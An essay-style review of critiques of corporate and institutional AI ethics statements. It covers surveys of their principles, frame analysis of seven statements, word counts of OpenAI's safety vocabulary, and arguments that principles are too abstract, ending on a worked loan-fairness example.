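# Critiques of the movement for ethical AI: principles, corporate ethics and who benefits

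## The spread of AI ethics statements since 2015

An AI ethics statement is a public document in which an organisation sets out values or principles for building and using artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, ministries, universities, professional societies, trade unions and a Vatican academy have issued them. Most consist of a short list of general principles, such as fairness, privacy or transparency, with a few lines on what each means for the people who build or use AI.

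The Tencent Research Institute, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, stated its transparency principle as follows: "Promote algorithmic transparency and algorithmic audit, to achieve understandable and explainable AI systems." It added that developers should explain automated decisions "when appropriate" and inform users about a system's purpose and limits. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) compares this with the transparency principle of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which wants people to be able to inspect the underlying models, explore the training data and see the reasoning behind each decision. PricewaterhouseCoopers's version would require a company to open its data, whereas a good help page would probably satisfy Tencent's.

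An ethics statement is looser than a code of ethics, which sets out written duties for the members of a profession or the staff of an organisation. Courts and regulators cannot enforce an ethics statement with penalties, as they can binding law.

### From OpenAI's founding to the boom of 2018

Documents of this kind existed before 2015. A British public research funder published principles of robotics in 2011. Between 2014 and 2016, the Obama White House issued reports on "big data" that expressed hope for the technology but warned about discrimination in credit, jobs and housing. *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) describes these reports in its critique of how seven well-known statements frame ethical AI.

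The oldest of those seven is OpenAI's. On 11 December 2015 OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, announced its founding in a text that *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the same day. Its backers included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The founders wanted to advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a financial return, and they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The passage is about who should have the technology and doesn't mention bias or privacy, which are standard topics in later statements.

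The Partnership on AI, a non-profit alliance of Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft with universities and civil rights groups as second-tier partners, published its tenets in 2016. In 2017 academics and industry practitioners in Montreal, a centre of AI research, launched the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, whose concern extends to "all sentient creatures". The Toronto Declaration followed in May 2018. Its drafters, mostly from human rights organisations such as Amnesty International and Access Now, based it on international human rights law, which already defines discrimination and prescribes remedies for it. Google published its AI Principles later that year and has since revised them. SAP, Sony and Deutsche Telekom also issued principles in 2018.

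People soon began to collect the statements. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu listed 27 sets of principles at the end of 2018 (*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, 2018). Jobin, Ienca and Vayena had found 84 documents by April 2019 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2019), and Ienca and Vayena raised the count to 116 in a report for the Council of Europe (*AI Ethics Guidelines*, 2020). Corrêa and colleagues collected 200. These totals somewhat exaggerate the growth, because the later teams had more time to search and included more kinds of document, such as practical guides and software tools. Publication dates are a better measure. Of the 200 documents, 129 date from the three years 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018 alone, an increase that Corrêa and colleagues call the "AI ethics boom".

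### What the two large reviews counted

No central register of ethics statements existed in 2019, and scholarly databases do not index them, so Jobin and colleagues combined several searches. They went through four web pages that list guidelines, checked the first 200 Google results for six phrases such as "AI principles", and followed the references in the documents they found. They included documents that an institution had issued in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, that referred to AI in the title or description, and that expressed a moral preference for some course of action. One researcher tagged the texts passage by passage, producing 3,457 labels. Of these, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers sorted that subset into eleven groups.

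| Principle | Documents, of 84 | Share | Some of the terms that Jobin and colleagues counted under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | non-bias, diversity, equality, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
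| Privacy | 47 | 56% | personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 49% | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, though five appear in more than half. The last column shows how much of that agreement comes from the breadth of the categories. A company that will test its data for bias and a campaign group that wants a right to compensation each add one to the count for justice. Jobin and colleagues found that issuers differ on what a principle means, why it matters, whom it concerns and how to put it into practice. They also give cases where two principles conflict. For example, larger and more varied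 datasets may reduce bias, but they can conflict with giving people more control over their own data.

Corrêa and colleagues started from AlgorithmWatch's inventory of 167 documents and another of 90 that continues the Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles project. They removed duplicates and searched the web for more documents in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Each team member read and coded a share of the documents by hand, and one member then checked all 200 for consistency. They identified 17 principles and published a dataset that lets anyone repeat the count. Transparency again came first, in 82.5% of the documents, ahead of security (78%), justice (75.5%), privacy (68.5%) and accountability (67%), according to The Week's *Challenges in implementing 'normative' AI guidelines, say researchers* (2023). The results closely match those of the earlier review, but the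 samples overlap (both include the Toronto Declaration and the guidelines of two software companies, Tieto and Sage), so they confirm the first count less strongly than results from an independent sample would.

Averages also hide differences between types of issuer. In the larger review, the most common principle was transparency in government documents (89.5%), reliability in company documents (87.5%) and fairness in documents from civil society groups (88.2%). *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, a review of 112 documents from 25 countries, likewise reports meaningful differences between the three sectors, although other studies had stressed consensus.

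Solidarity, the least frequent principle in the 2019 count, mostly concerns jobs. It calls for a social safety net for people whom AI puts out of work and for sharing the gains. In the 2023 count, labour rights were among the four least frequent principles, along with truthfulness, intellectual property and children's rights. Corrêa and colleagues take such gaps as a sign of neglect of the harm the technology does and of who might misuse it. They add that text-generating AI has made the near-absence of truthfulness look dated.

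The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34 of the 84 documents in the first review, and African and South American countries appeared only through international bodies. The second review had more than twice as many documents and a partly Brazilian team that read Portuguese and Spanish, but it found a similar distribution. The United States supplied 58 documents, the United Kingdom 24, Germany 20, and Canada and China 11 each, while Latin America supplied seven and Africa one. Part of this imbalance comes from how the reviews were done. Neither team searched in Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, and a search for "guidelines" misses countries that addressed the issues in other ways, such as through legislation. Corrêa and colleagues cite research that found data protection and privacy laws in 17 of the 55 member states of the African Union. Counts of published ethics statements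 are therefore a poor guide to where people think about the ethics of AI.

### The events behind the statements, and the turn to "safety"

Several scandals occurred during the boom in AI ethics statements. In 2016 journalists examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They found that black people were almost twice as likely as white people to be labelled higher-risk but not reoffend. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone for the first time. In the same year the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used personal data without consent to profile voters and target them with advertisements. Researchers had also shown that facial recognition software often failed on black faces.

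Corrêa and colleagues offer the first three events as possible causes, but the scandals of 2018 cannot explain the Montreal Declaration or the other statements of 2017. The link is more direct for some bodies. Axon, the company formerly called Taser, set up an ethics board of police officials and AI researchers after criticism of its move into police body cameras and automated video analysis. Jobin and colleagues mention a motive besides public alarm, which is issuers' strong interest in shaping the ethics of AI to suit their own priorities.

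Since then, at least one company, OpenAI, has changed its vocabulary. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in 424 articles published on the company's website between December 2015 and July 2025. "Safe" and its variants rose from 30 occurrences in 2018 to 687 in 2024, and "risk" rose from 11 to 386. "Responsible" rose from 3 to a peak of 50 in 2023. Variants of "ethics" appeared in only 16 of the articles, and the article with the most of them announces the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title, at Uber, included the word. The word was more common in OpenAI's research papers, appearing in 31 of the 180, and two of the three papers that used it most had outside co-authors.

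These are yearly totals, so they rise with the amount that OpenAI publishes. The website articles did not contain the word "ethics" at all before 2019, so the totals do not show the company abandoning it. The language of safety, risk and responsibility grew around it. Wilfley and colleagues think this language favours technical and compliance staff over social scientists and people affected by AI, and they count the pattern as ethics washing.

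Ethics washing means using ethical language or bodies to look responsible without changing conduct. Word counts alone cannot establish it because they do not measure conduct, and a company might drop the word "ethics" while testing its products more carefully than before. Industry capture means that those who ought to study or regulate an industry come to serve its interests, with or without intent. This can happen without anyone lying or publishing anything. For example, a university department that depends on a company's grants might slowly become less willing to study awkward topics.

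A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often to a government, that carries no legal penalty if the company breaks it. Corrêa and colleagues placed 24% of their documents in a broader category, self-regulation and voluntary self-commitment, which also includes promises by professional associations and charities.

### Four claims that critics run together

Critics of ethics statements tend to make four claims together: the statements are vague, nobody enforces them, they displace law, and they don't change who holds power. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, links vagueness to the displacement of law within a few lines. Some critics accuse industry-sponsored initiatives of trying to delay regulation, and Mittelstadt finds the charge hard to dismiss because the initiatives have mostly produced high-level principles with few specific recommendations.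 The suspicion may well be fair, but a close reading of the principles can show only that they are vague, not that they have delayed regulation.

Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of the documents they reviewed as guidelines without legal force, and only 18.7% of the government documents propose binding rules. A document without legal force may still constrain a company through a contract, or through staff who refuse to work on what it forbids. The claim about power concerns who controls the technology and who profits from it, and even a clear, well-enforced rule about bias might change neither.

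An invented case shows that each claim can hold without the other three. A company sells landlords a program that scores applicants for flats. It promises that the rate at which the program wrongly rejects good tenants will differ by no more than two percentage points between ethnic groups, and its contract lets an outside auditor fine it for any breach. The city council passes a law giving every applicant a right of appeal. A tenants' association owns the applicants' records and collects half the fees. None of the four claims is true in this case, but changing one feature at a time can make each true separately.

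- The company promises only that its scores will be "fair". The statement is now vague, though the auditor can still fine the company, by the auditor's own idea of fairness.
- The two-point promise stays, but the auditor loses the power to fine. The promise is exact and nobody enforces it.
- The council reads the statement, decides that the company has the matter in hand, and drops its bill. An exact promise with a working penalty has displaced a law.
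- The company keeps the records and all the fees. The promise, the fine and the right of appeal are all in place, and the tenants have no more control over the program, and no larger share of what it earns, than they had before the company wrote a word about ethics.

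## The view that ethics statements narrow the debate

Counting the principles in ethics statements shows which values the issuers mention, but not what they assume, such as the idea that somebody will build the technology whatever the public thinks of it. Greene and colleagues looked for such assumptions in seven prominent statements. They concluded that the issuers had borrowed the language of earlier critics and fitted it into a narrow view in which technical experts improve a technology that nobody can stop. This criticism differs from the complaint that the statements are vague, because a company can describe exactly how it will test a product for bias without ever asking whether to sell it.

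The seven statements were the Montreal and Toronto declarations and statements from OpenAI, the Partnership on AI, the police supplier Axon, the Center for Humane Technology and FATML (Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning). Former Google and Mozilla employees founded the Center for Humane Technology to campaign against addictive design in social media. FATML was a series of research meetings for computer scientists, statisticians and ethicists.

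### Frames and moral backgrounds

Frame analysis studies which problems and solutions a text makes prominent and which it leaves out. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, says that a frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. In American news during the cold war, for example, the problem was a civil war abroad, the cause was communist rebels, the judgment was that they were atheist aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side.

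Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as evidence that frames matter. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes against it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The experimenters found that 72% chose the certain option. When they described the same programmes by how many people would die, only 22% chose it.

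Greene and colleagues argue that a debate about how to build AI well leaves out the option of not building it. Such omissions can matter as much as wording. Before the Gulf War of 1991, for example, American news reports presented two responses to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: immediate war, or sanctions probably followed by war. The press gave little coverage to negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the idea gained few supporters and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

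They also borrow from the sociology of business ethics. In *The Moral Background* (2014), a history of American business ethics from the 1850s to the 1930s, Gabriel Abend distinguishes between what people do, what they consider right, and the shared assumptions that make moral argument possible. He calls those assumptions the moral background. In an interview with Gudova (2016), Abend compared it to everything that has to be done in a theatre before the play begins, such as writing the script, building the stage and hanging the lights. For example, people can argue about whether a factory exploits its workers only if their society has a concept of exploitation.

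Abend's *How to Tell the History of Business Ethics* (2016) lists six dimensions of the background: the reasons people give for being moral, the moral concepts they have, which things they think can be judged morally, the arguments they accept, whether they believe moral questions have objective answers, and what they believe the world contains. Two groups can give the same advice against different backgrounds. Christian writers told American merchants to be honest because honesty was right and God knew their motives. Later business ethicists, who appealed to science and professional standards, told merchants to be honest because it would pay. In Abend's reading, the advice has hardly changed since Richard Steele, an English minister, published a manual for tradesmen in 1684.

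Abend also describes a cycle. After a scandal or a crash, journalists and activists denounce business. Business leaders admit some fault, but blame a few wrongdoers and deny that the system needs to change. The government may appoint a commission or pass a law. Universities start ethics courses, companies write codes, and sceptics call the codes window dressing. Interest fades until the next scandal. In 1924 the United States Chamber of Commerce condemned unfair competition and waste in fifteen "Principles of Business Conduct", which many trade associations adopted. One of the principles was that business should make "restrictive legislation unnecessary" through its own good behaviour.

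Greene and colleagues see the same routine in Facebook's scandals and apologies. The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't show that the two routines are the same. Abend studied only the United States and says he doesn't know whether his claims hold elsewhere. He also declines to judge motives, because readers can't tell from a public document whether its author meant it.

### Seven shared assumptions

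Greene labelled passages in the seven statements using inductive coding, in which the labels come from the texts rather than from a list drawn up beforehand. For example, a passage that stressed academic credentials received the label "expertise". The label grew to cover any decision that seemed to need expert knowledge, and then split into technical and legal expertise. Hoffmann and Stark reviewed the results and noted where the statements diverged, which sometimes sent the team back to the texts. The team ended with seven themes.

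"Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer" uses the phrase "Universal concerns, objectively measured" for the idea that AI affects everyone in ways that people can agree on and measure. The Center for Humane Technology's website showed a cartoon brain covered with red notification icons above the words "There's an invisible problem that's affecting all of society." FATML's organisers wanted to tackle discrimination with "computationally rigorous methods", and under their principles developers should log errors and uncertainty. The Toronto Declaration's drafters also claimed to speak for everyone, but they based that claim on human rights law rather than on the brain, as the Center did.

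If the harms are measurable, it seems natural to leave them to people who can measure them, which is the theme of "expert oversight". The Partnership on AI described its engagement with experts separately from its engagement with "other stakeholders", a group that ranged from individual users to large corporate customers. Greene and colleagues sum up the division: "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them." The statements are less one-sided than this summary suggests. In the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, the members promise to "educate and listen to the public" and to be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders. *The Toronto Declaration* goes further, in a passage that Greene and colleagues do not discuss. Its optional steps for states include giving affected groups "decision-making power", rather than only consulting them, when officials design, test and review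 a system.

"Values-driven determinism" combines two beliefs that are hard to reconcile, that AI is coming whatever anyone does and that people are responsible for the values they build into it. The Partnership wrote that AI would "undoubtedly" disrupt the labour market. The Montreal drafters asked what kinds of discrimination AI might create, as if it acted by itself, but also whether its development should try to reduce inequality, which implies that people direct it. Greene and colleagues suggest that the belief in experts eases this tension by giving experts the job of directing AI and leaving everyone else to adapt.

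The fourth theme, "design as locus of ethical scrutiny", is that ethical scrutiny falls on the design of products and not on the businesses behind them. The Montreal drafters raised the concentration of wealth and power in a few AI companies, but the resulting principle concerned developing AI that promotes justice and reduces discrimination. The Center for Humane Technology attacked companies that profit from capturing attention, but mostly proposed changes to the design of their products. Facebook soon took up the slogan "time well spent" and Google added "digital wellness" tools to its Android phones, while both went on selling advertisements. Greene and colleagues compare the statements to professional codes of ethics, which often set out an individual engineer's duties without addressing whether the firm should be in that line of business at all. This gap is serious in AI because only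 companies with huge amounts of data and capital can work at the front of the field, and they also buy up smaller rivals.

When business decisions are not open to debate, the remaining remedy is "better building". Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told the Washington Post that it would be "naive and counterproductive" to say the police shouldn't have the new technologies. The company's ethics board was supposed to ensure that Axon developed them responsibly, but it had no veto, and most of its members resigned in 2022. The Montreal drafters asked whether an autonomous system should ever be able to kill an animal, but their principles list the good things AI should bring about.

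Axon's board also illustrates "stakeholder-driven legitimacy", the idea that a decision becomes ethical because many parties have discussed it. The board was to publish reports that would "demonstrate a commitment to public transparency", but a company can keep that commitment and still ignore every recommendation the board makes.

The last theme, "machine translation", here means the demand that systems be open to explanation, so that the machine in effect joins the consultation. FATML's *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, a guide for developers and product managers, defines accountability as including an obligation to report, explain or justify an algorithm's decisions. The Montreal drafters asked whether a chatbot may give medical or legal advice to someone who doesn't know it is a chatbot. A person refused a loan can use an explanation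 of this kind to find a mistake in the data, but it gives them no say in whether the bank uses the program.

Greene and colleagues call the seven themes the moral background of ethical AI. Some fit Abend's scheme well. The view that design is open to moral judgment but business decisions are not is an assumption about what people can judge, and inevitability is an assumption about what the world is like. "Better building" looks more like an ordinary recommendation, which Abend would place on the level of norms. The distinction matters because people can openly dispute a recommendation but don't notice the background assumptions that influence them.

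### The option of not building

In 1968 the philosopher Karl Popper lectured in Vienna on the moral responsibility of the scientist, and his audience understood that he meant nuclear and biological weapons. Greene and colleagues use the story to explain that the issuers of AI ethics statements were trying to create a consensus about which threats matter and which people and tools should address them. For biological weapons, the agreed response came to include a ban on making them, set out in a 1972 treaty.

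Greene and colleagues write that no statement in the sample offers "not building" as an alternative. The issuers present doing something new as a duty and refraining as at most a suggestion. The closest to an exception is the Toronto Declaration, which says companies "should consider not deploying" a system where the risk of discrimination is too high or impossible to reduce. Greene and colleagues add that there are no other red lines for states or companies.

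That addition is wrong. The paper itself quotes the Partnership's promise to oppose AI that "would violate international conventions or human rights". Under the Toronto Declaration, states "must refrain" from using tools that discriminate and should not use unaccountable systems in high-risk settings. A later version on the declaration's website, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, is firmer about companies. It drops the word "consider" and says they "should not deploy" a system where the risk is too high.

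OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a harder case for this view. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that companies would race to build AGI without time for safety precautions. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Typically, this would apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Greene and colleagues quote only the description of the rival project and leave out the promise, which commits a company to give up its own attempt. None of their themes would lead a reader to expect such a commitment. But OpenAI would then help the rival finish, and the passage doesn't include the option of leaving AGI unbuilt.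 The passage is therefore evidence against the claim that companies never offered to stop, but it supports the claim that they treated the technology as inevitable.

The sample closed in May 2018. In June Google published its AI Principles with a list of applications that it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
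- weapons whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Greene and colleagues mention Google's principles only as a sign that the genre was growing, and do not analyse them. The list shows that their finding does not hold for all company statements, since one of the largest AI companies had now put "not building" in writing. A month later, more than 160 companies and groups and 2,400 individuals pledged not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global AI experts sign agreement aimed at avoiding dangers of artificial intelligence*.

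The same evidence is more consistent with the rest of the critique. Google's list excluded extreme uses and uses that international law or accepted norms already condemned. It did not restrict advertising, which brought in most of the company's revenue. The list followed a revolt by Google employees against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, so the pressure behind it came from staff who refused to do the work, not from an expert panel. Google dropped the list in 2025. A more defensible version of the finding is that issuers of ethics statements sometimes rule out weapons and human rights abuses, but hardly ever ask whether an ordinary commercial product ought to exist.

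### Criticism that companies hear and change

Researchers in the field of values in design had argued for decades that technology is never neutral, because designers build values into it. Greene and colleagues were surprised to find that the issuers of ethics statements agreed, which was a significant concession from an industry that tended to call its products neutral tools. FATML's principles, for example, state that people create algorithms and are responsible for them, and that "'The algorithm did it' is not an acceptable excuse".

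Greene and colleagues, scholars used to being ignored, now worried that their criticisms might be "heard but transformed into something we might not recognize". The issuers of ethics statements had adopted the field's procedures, such as reflecting on values and consulting widely, but often without its stated aims of social justice and equal chances to flourish. They had also settled on one account of harm, in which poor ethics leads to bad design, which then causes harm. Greene and colleagues think it equally plausible that harm comes from new tools interacting in ways nobody intended, or from large corporations dominating politics without answering to voters. If corporate power is the cause, more conscientious designers will do little to reduce the harm.

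When evidence showed that facial recognition failed on black faces, companies responded by making it more accurate. Critics cite this, along with the fate of "time well spent", as an example of a criticism turned into a product improvement. The charge of co-optation needs a test, because otherwise companies could be faulted both for ignoring their critics and for listening to them. A fair test is whether the company met the critics' demand or only used their words. Facebook's adoption of the slogan looks like co-optation if the demand was to stop making money from attention, but it may have been a partial success if the demand was for less distracting products.

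The Toronto Declaration shows influence running in the other direction. Its drafters put the word "ethics" in quotation marks and contrasted it with human rights law, which they described as "universal, binding and actionable". Amnesty International, which helped to write it, had found human rights standards "largely missing" from the debate on AI ethics, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Toronto Declaration aims to put human rights front and centre*. One of the seven statements was therefore a criticism of the kind of debate the sample is meant to represent. Greene and colleagues note several differences between it and the other statements but still count it as an example of the shared frame.

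Greene and colleagues point to two movements as alternatives. Under the slogan #TechWontBuildIt, technology workers demanded a say in what their employers make and opposed software for war and for detaining immigrants. The Movement for Black Lives includes abolitionists, who want to end police surveillance and return the money spent on it to the communities under surveillance. With Axon's body cameras, for example, reviewers concerned with ethical design would check whether the software that analyses the footage is accurate for everyone. Axon's engineers, if they had a vote, could decide not to write it. Abolitionists would ask what else the city could buy with the money. Greene and colleagues name the two movements as subjects for later research, so they offer no evidence of how well either approach works.

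### How much seven texts can support

Greene and colleagues picked the statements because they were prominent, which is reasonable for studying influential documents but poor for learning what is typical. None of the seven came from a government or from Asia, Africa or Latin America. The statements also differ in kind. The Center for Humane Technology was mainly concerned with social media, and Axon's text announced an advisory board.

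The coding depended heavily on one reader. Two co-authors checked the themes, but the paper gives no measure of how often a second person, working alone, would have labelled the same passages the same way. The missed red lines in the Toronto Declaration suggest that this was a real weakness. The team also drew the themes from the same texts it used to illustrate them. A stronger test would apply the seven themes to documents the team had not read.

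The two large reviews of ethics statements give this view some indirect support. Few statements in the first review mention solidarity, and few in the second mention labour rights, which fits the claim that the debate largely leaves out who gains and who loses. The reviews don't show how often the statements consider "not building", because neither team counted how often issuers ruled out a use.

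Greene and colleagues place the statements closer to conventional business ethics than to workplace democracy or prison abolitionism. This may well be correct, but they coded only the statements, so the comparison rests on their general knowledge of the other traditions. Abend, by contrast, could describe two moral backgrounds because he had read hundreds of business ethicists and compared one type of text with another.

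The largest gap in the evidence is between the texts and the debate they are supposed to have narrowed. Greene and colleagues had no access to the meetings at which the issuers chose whom to invite, and they say they are speculating when they suggest that critical researchers were left out. They also did not study readers, and Entman warns that a frame found in a text may not influence anyone, since people bring their own ideas to what they read. To show that the statements narrowed the debate, someone would have to compare what legislators, journalists or engineers discussed before and after the statements were published. Politicians still pursued at least one option that the statements neglected. In May 2019, four months after the paper appeared, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition.

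### OpenAI's vocabulary from 2015 to 2025

Wilfley and colleagues followed a single company, OpenAI, for almost ten years, so their study can show change over time, which a study of seven documents from one moment cannot. They grouped related words in OpenAI's texts into 75 concepts and counted each concept by year. They then read the passages on ethics.

Eleven of the 16 website articles that contain a form of the word "ethics" use it only once, and the other five use it two or three times, often in stock phrases such as "ethical standards". OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word "ethics" in the body. When Wilfley and colleagues mapped which topics appeared together in the website's articles, safety was the central topic, linked to governance, security and transparency, and ethics did not form a topic of its own.

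The comparison most likely to be quoted is the one for 2024, with seven mentions of ethics against 687 of "safe" and its variants. It probably overstates the gap, because the seven seems to be a count of articles, while the 687 is a count of words. The yearly figures for ethics add up to 16, the number of articles that contain the word, yet five of those articles use it more than once. Even if all five date from 2024 and use the word three times each, the year's total would be 17 mentions, and "safe" and its variants would still appear about 40 times as often.

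A trend is harder to find. Wilfley and colleagues write that OpenAI "increasingly omits an ethics vocabulary", but their figure for ethics was highest in 2024. By their counts, "safe" appeared about 60 times for each use of "ethics" in 2019, 12 times in 2021 and 98 times in 2024. Because "ethics" appears so rarely, one extra article can change the ratio a great deal. They studied only OpenAI, so they cannot tell whether the pattern is peculiar to the company or common in the industry, and they recommend that future research make that comparison.

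Raw word counts can mislead. "Policy" appeared 143 times on the website in 2017, 10 times in 2020 and 122 times in 2024. The early uses were mostly jargon from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error in which a "policy" is the rule a program follows to choose its actions, so the counts don't show that OpenAI lost interest in public policy and then regained it. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this because they also examined the phrases around the word. Uses of "safe" rose from 30 in 2018 to 121 in 2019, but some of those came from the name of Safety Gym, software that OpenAI released that year.

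Entman made a related objection to studies that merely count terms, since a word in a headline and a word in passing do not carry equal weight with readers. Word counts show which vocabulary a company prefers in public and roughly when the preference changed, and anyone can repeat them. They don't show which harms the vocabulary covers. Articles about protecting children, racial bias in a chatbot's answers and biological weapons could each add to the total for "safe", and many ethics statements would include the first two subjects. Word counts also can't show whether talk of safety favours technical staff, as Wilfley and colleagues believe. Testing that would require knowing whom OpenAI hired, consulted and listened to.

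A word that a company uses often can also disappear from its most important texts. In 2024, when the use of "safe" peaked on the website, OpenAI cut the mission statement in its tax filing to a single sentence about making AGI benefit all of humanity. Willison (2026) pointed out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the new version doesn't mention safety. Gioino (2026) counted six changes to the statement in nine years, including this one, in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles without the promise to step aside for a safer project, as Euronews (2026) reported. The original passage used "safety" twice, so a word count would show the loss of that promise as two fewer mentions.

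## The view that principles are too abstract to guide decisions

An engineer can agree with an ethics statement and still not know what to build. Mittelstadt, who doesn't object to the values in such statements, develops this criticism by comparing AI development with medicine, where ethical principles have a longer record. He argues that doctors can work with such general principles because of the institutions around them, and that AI developers mostly lack those institutions.

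### The model from medicine

The four principles of medical ethics are respect for a patient's autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set them out in a 1970s textbook, in an approach known as principlism. No principle automatically outranks the others. If a patient refuses a treatment that would probably save her life, autonomy conflicts with beneficence, and the principles give her, her family and her doctors a shared vocabulary for the dispute.

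In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI proposed four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people should be able to understand how a system reaches its decisions. The first three closely resemble the principles of medical ethics. Borrowing them made sense because medical ethics is the best-studied branch of applied ethics, and its principles were already part of medical training and hospital policy.

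AI ethics statements in general follow the medical model less closely. In the count by Jobin and colleagues, most statements leave out beneficence and autonomy, and the most common principle, transparency, is not one of the four principles of medical ethics.

### Four things that AI development lacks

Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, even when they disagree about how to reach it. Professional codes and the law turn that aim into a fiduciary duty, which requires doctors to put their patients' interests before their own. AI has no equivalent of the patient. When a bank buys a credit program, the bank wants to cut its losses, the developer wants to sell the program, and the applicant wants a loan. The developer's staff answer to managers and ultimately to shareholders. Mittelstadt therefore expects the parties to compete over what a principle requires, whereas a medical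 team would cooperate.

Medicine also faces commercial pressure, since hospitals have budgets and private companies develop many new treatments. Mittelstadt anticipates this objection and replies that strict regulation stops them from putting profit before patients. His reply somewhat weakens his distinction between medicine and AI development, because it suggests that AI developers' lack of a common aim matters less than the lack of comparable regulation. He accepts that the principles could count as a success if AI ethics led to a law that gave developers similar duties.

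Medicine also has a long professional history of deciding what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, directed doctors to do what was best for their patients, with little regard for what the patients wanted. Later codes gave patients more say, and the current one covers many particular practices and technologies. AI developers have no comparable record to consult. The two largest computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, have codes of ethics, but Mittelstadt finds them short and theoretical compared with medicine's. AI developers also come from different disciplines, work in large teams spread over several countries, and may never learn how their choices affected people. A surgeon usually sees the result of a botched operation, but an engineer who picks the training data for a credit program may never hear from rejected applicants.

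Principles are also hard to translate into practice. Hospitals rarely apply the four principles directly. Ethics committees, professional boards and earlier cases have turned them into policies, so a doctor can consult the rules on consent without first working out a theory of autonomy. Software researchers have devised methods too, such as value-sensitive design, in which designers identify the people a product will affect and the values at stake. Mittelstadt objects that researchers have tried these methods mostly in universities. The methods bring values into the discussion but can't establish how far the finished product respects them, and a company in a hurry may skip them because consultation costs money.

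The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose a licence and face a malpractice suit, whereas a programmer expelled from the ACM can go on programming. Mittelstadt considers penalties essential because studies of codes of ethics, including an experiment with software developers, suggest that unenforced codes have little effect.

### Why agreement on fairness settles so little

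Mittelstadt also objects that principles use words such as "fairness" and "dignity", which name essentially contested concepts. Reasonable people dispute the proper meaning of these concepts on political or moral grounds. The philosopher Gallie (1956), who coined the term, explained it in *Essentially Contested Concepts* with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team relies on fast bowling and another on straight bowling. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best. All of them are using the word properly. Good bowling involves speed, direction, height and spin, and the supporters rank these differently.

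Gallie requires that a concept of this kind be used to praise an achievement with several parts, which people can rank in different orders. What counts as the achievement must also be able to change unpredictably with circumstances. People who use the concept must know that others dispute their use of it.

A critic might say the supporters mean two different things, fast bowling and straight bowling, and that the quarrel would end if they said so. Gallie answered that all the teams model their play on the same admired example, such as a great past team, but disagree about what made it great. He thought such disputes rest on respectable arguments, even though no argument can settle them.

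A lender that promises to be fair runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a bank uses a tool that flags loan applicants who are likely to default, and refuses everyone it flags. Two groups have 100 applicants each. In the first, 50 would default, and in the second, 20 would. In each group, the tool catches 80% of the applicants who would default, and 80% of the people it flags would default.

| | First group | Second group |
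|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Defaulters whom the tool flags | 40 | 16 |
| Sound applicants whom the tool flags | 10 | 4 |
| All applicants whom the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Share of sound applicants wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

In the first group, the tool catches 40 of the 50 defaulters and also flags 10 people who would have repaid. In the second group, it catches 16 of the 20 defaulters and also flags four people who would have repaid. The bank can truthfully say that a flag means the same thing in both groups, since 80% of the people flagged in each are defaulters. But an applicant who would repay is four times as likely to be wrongly refused in the first group as in the second.

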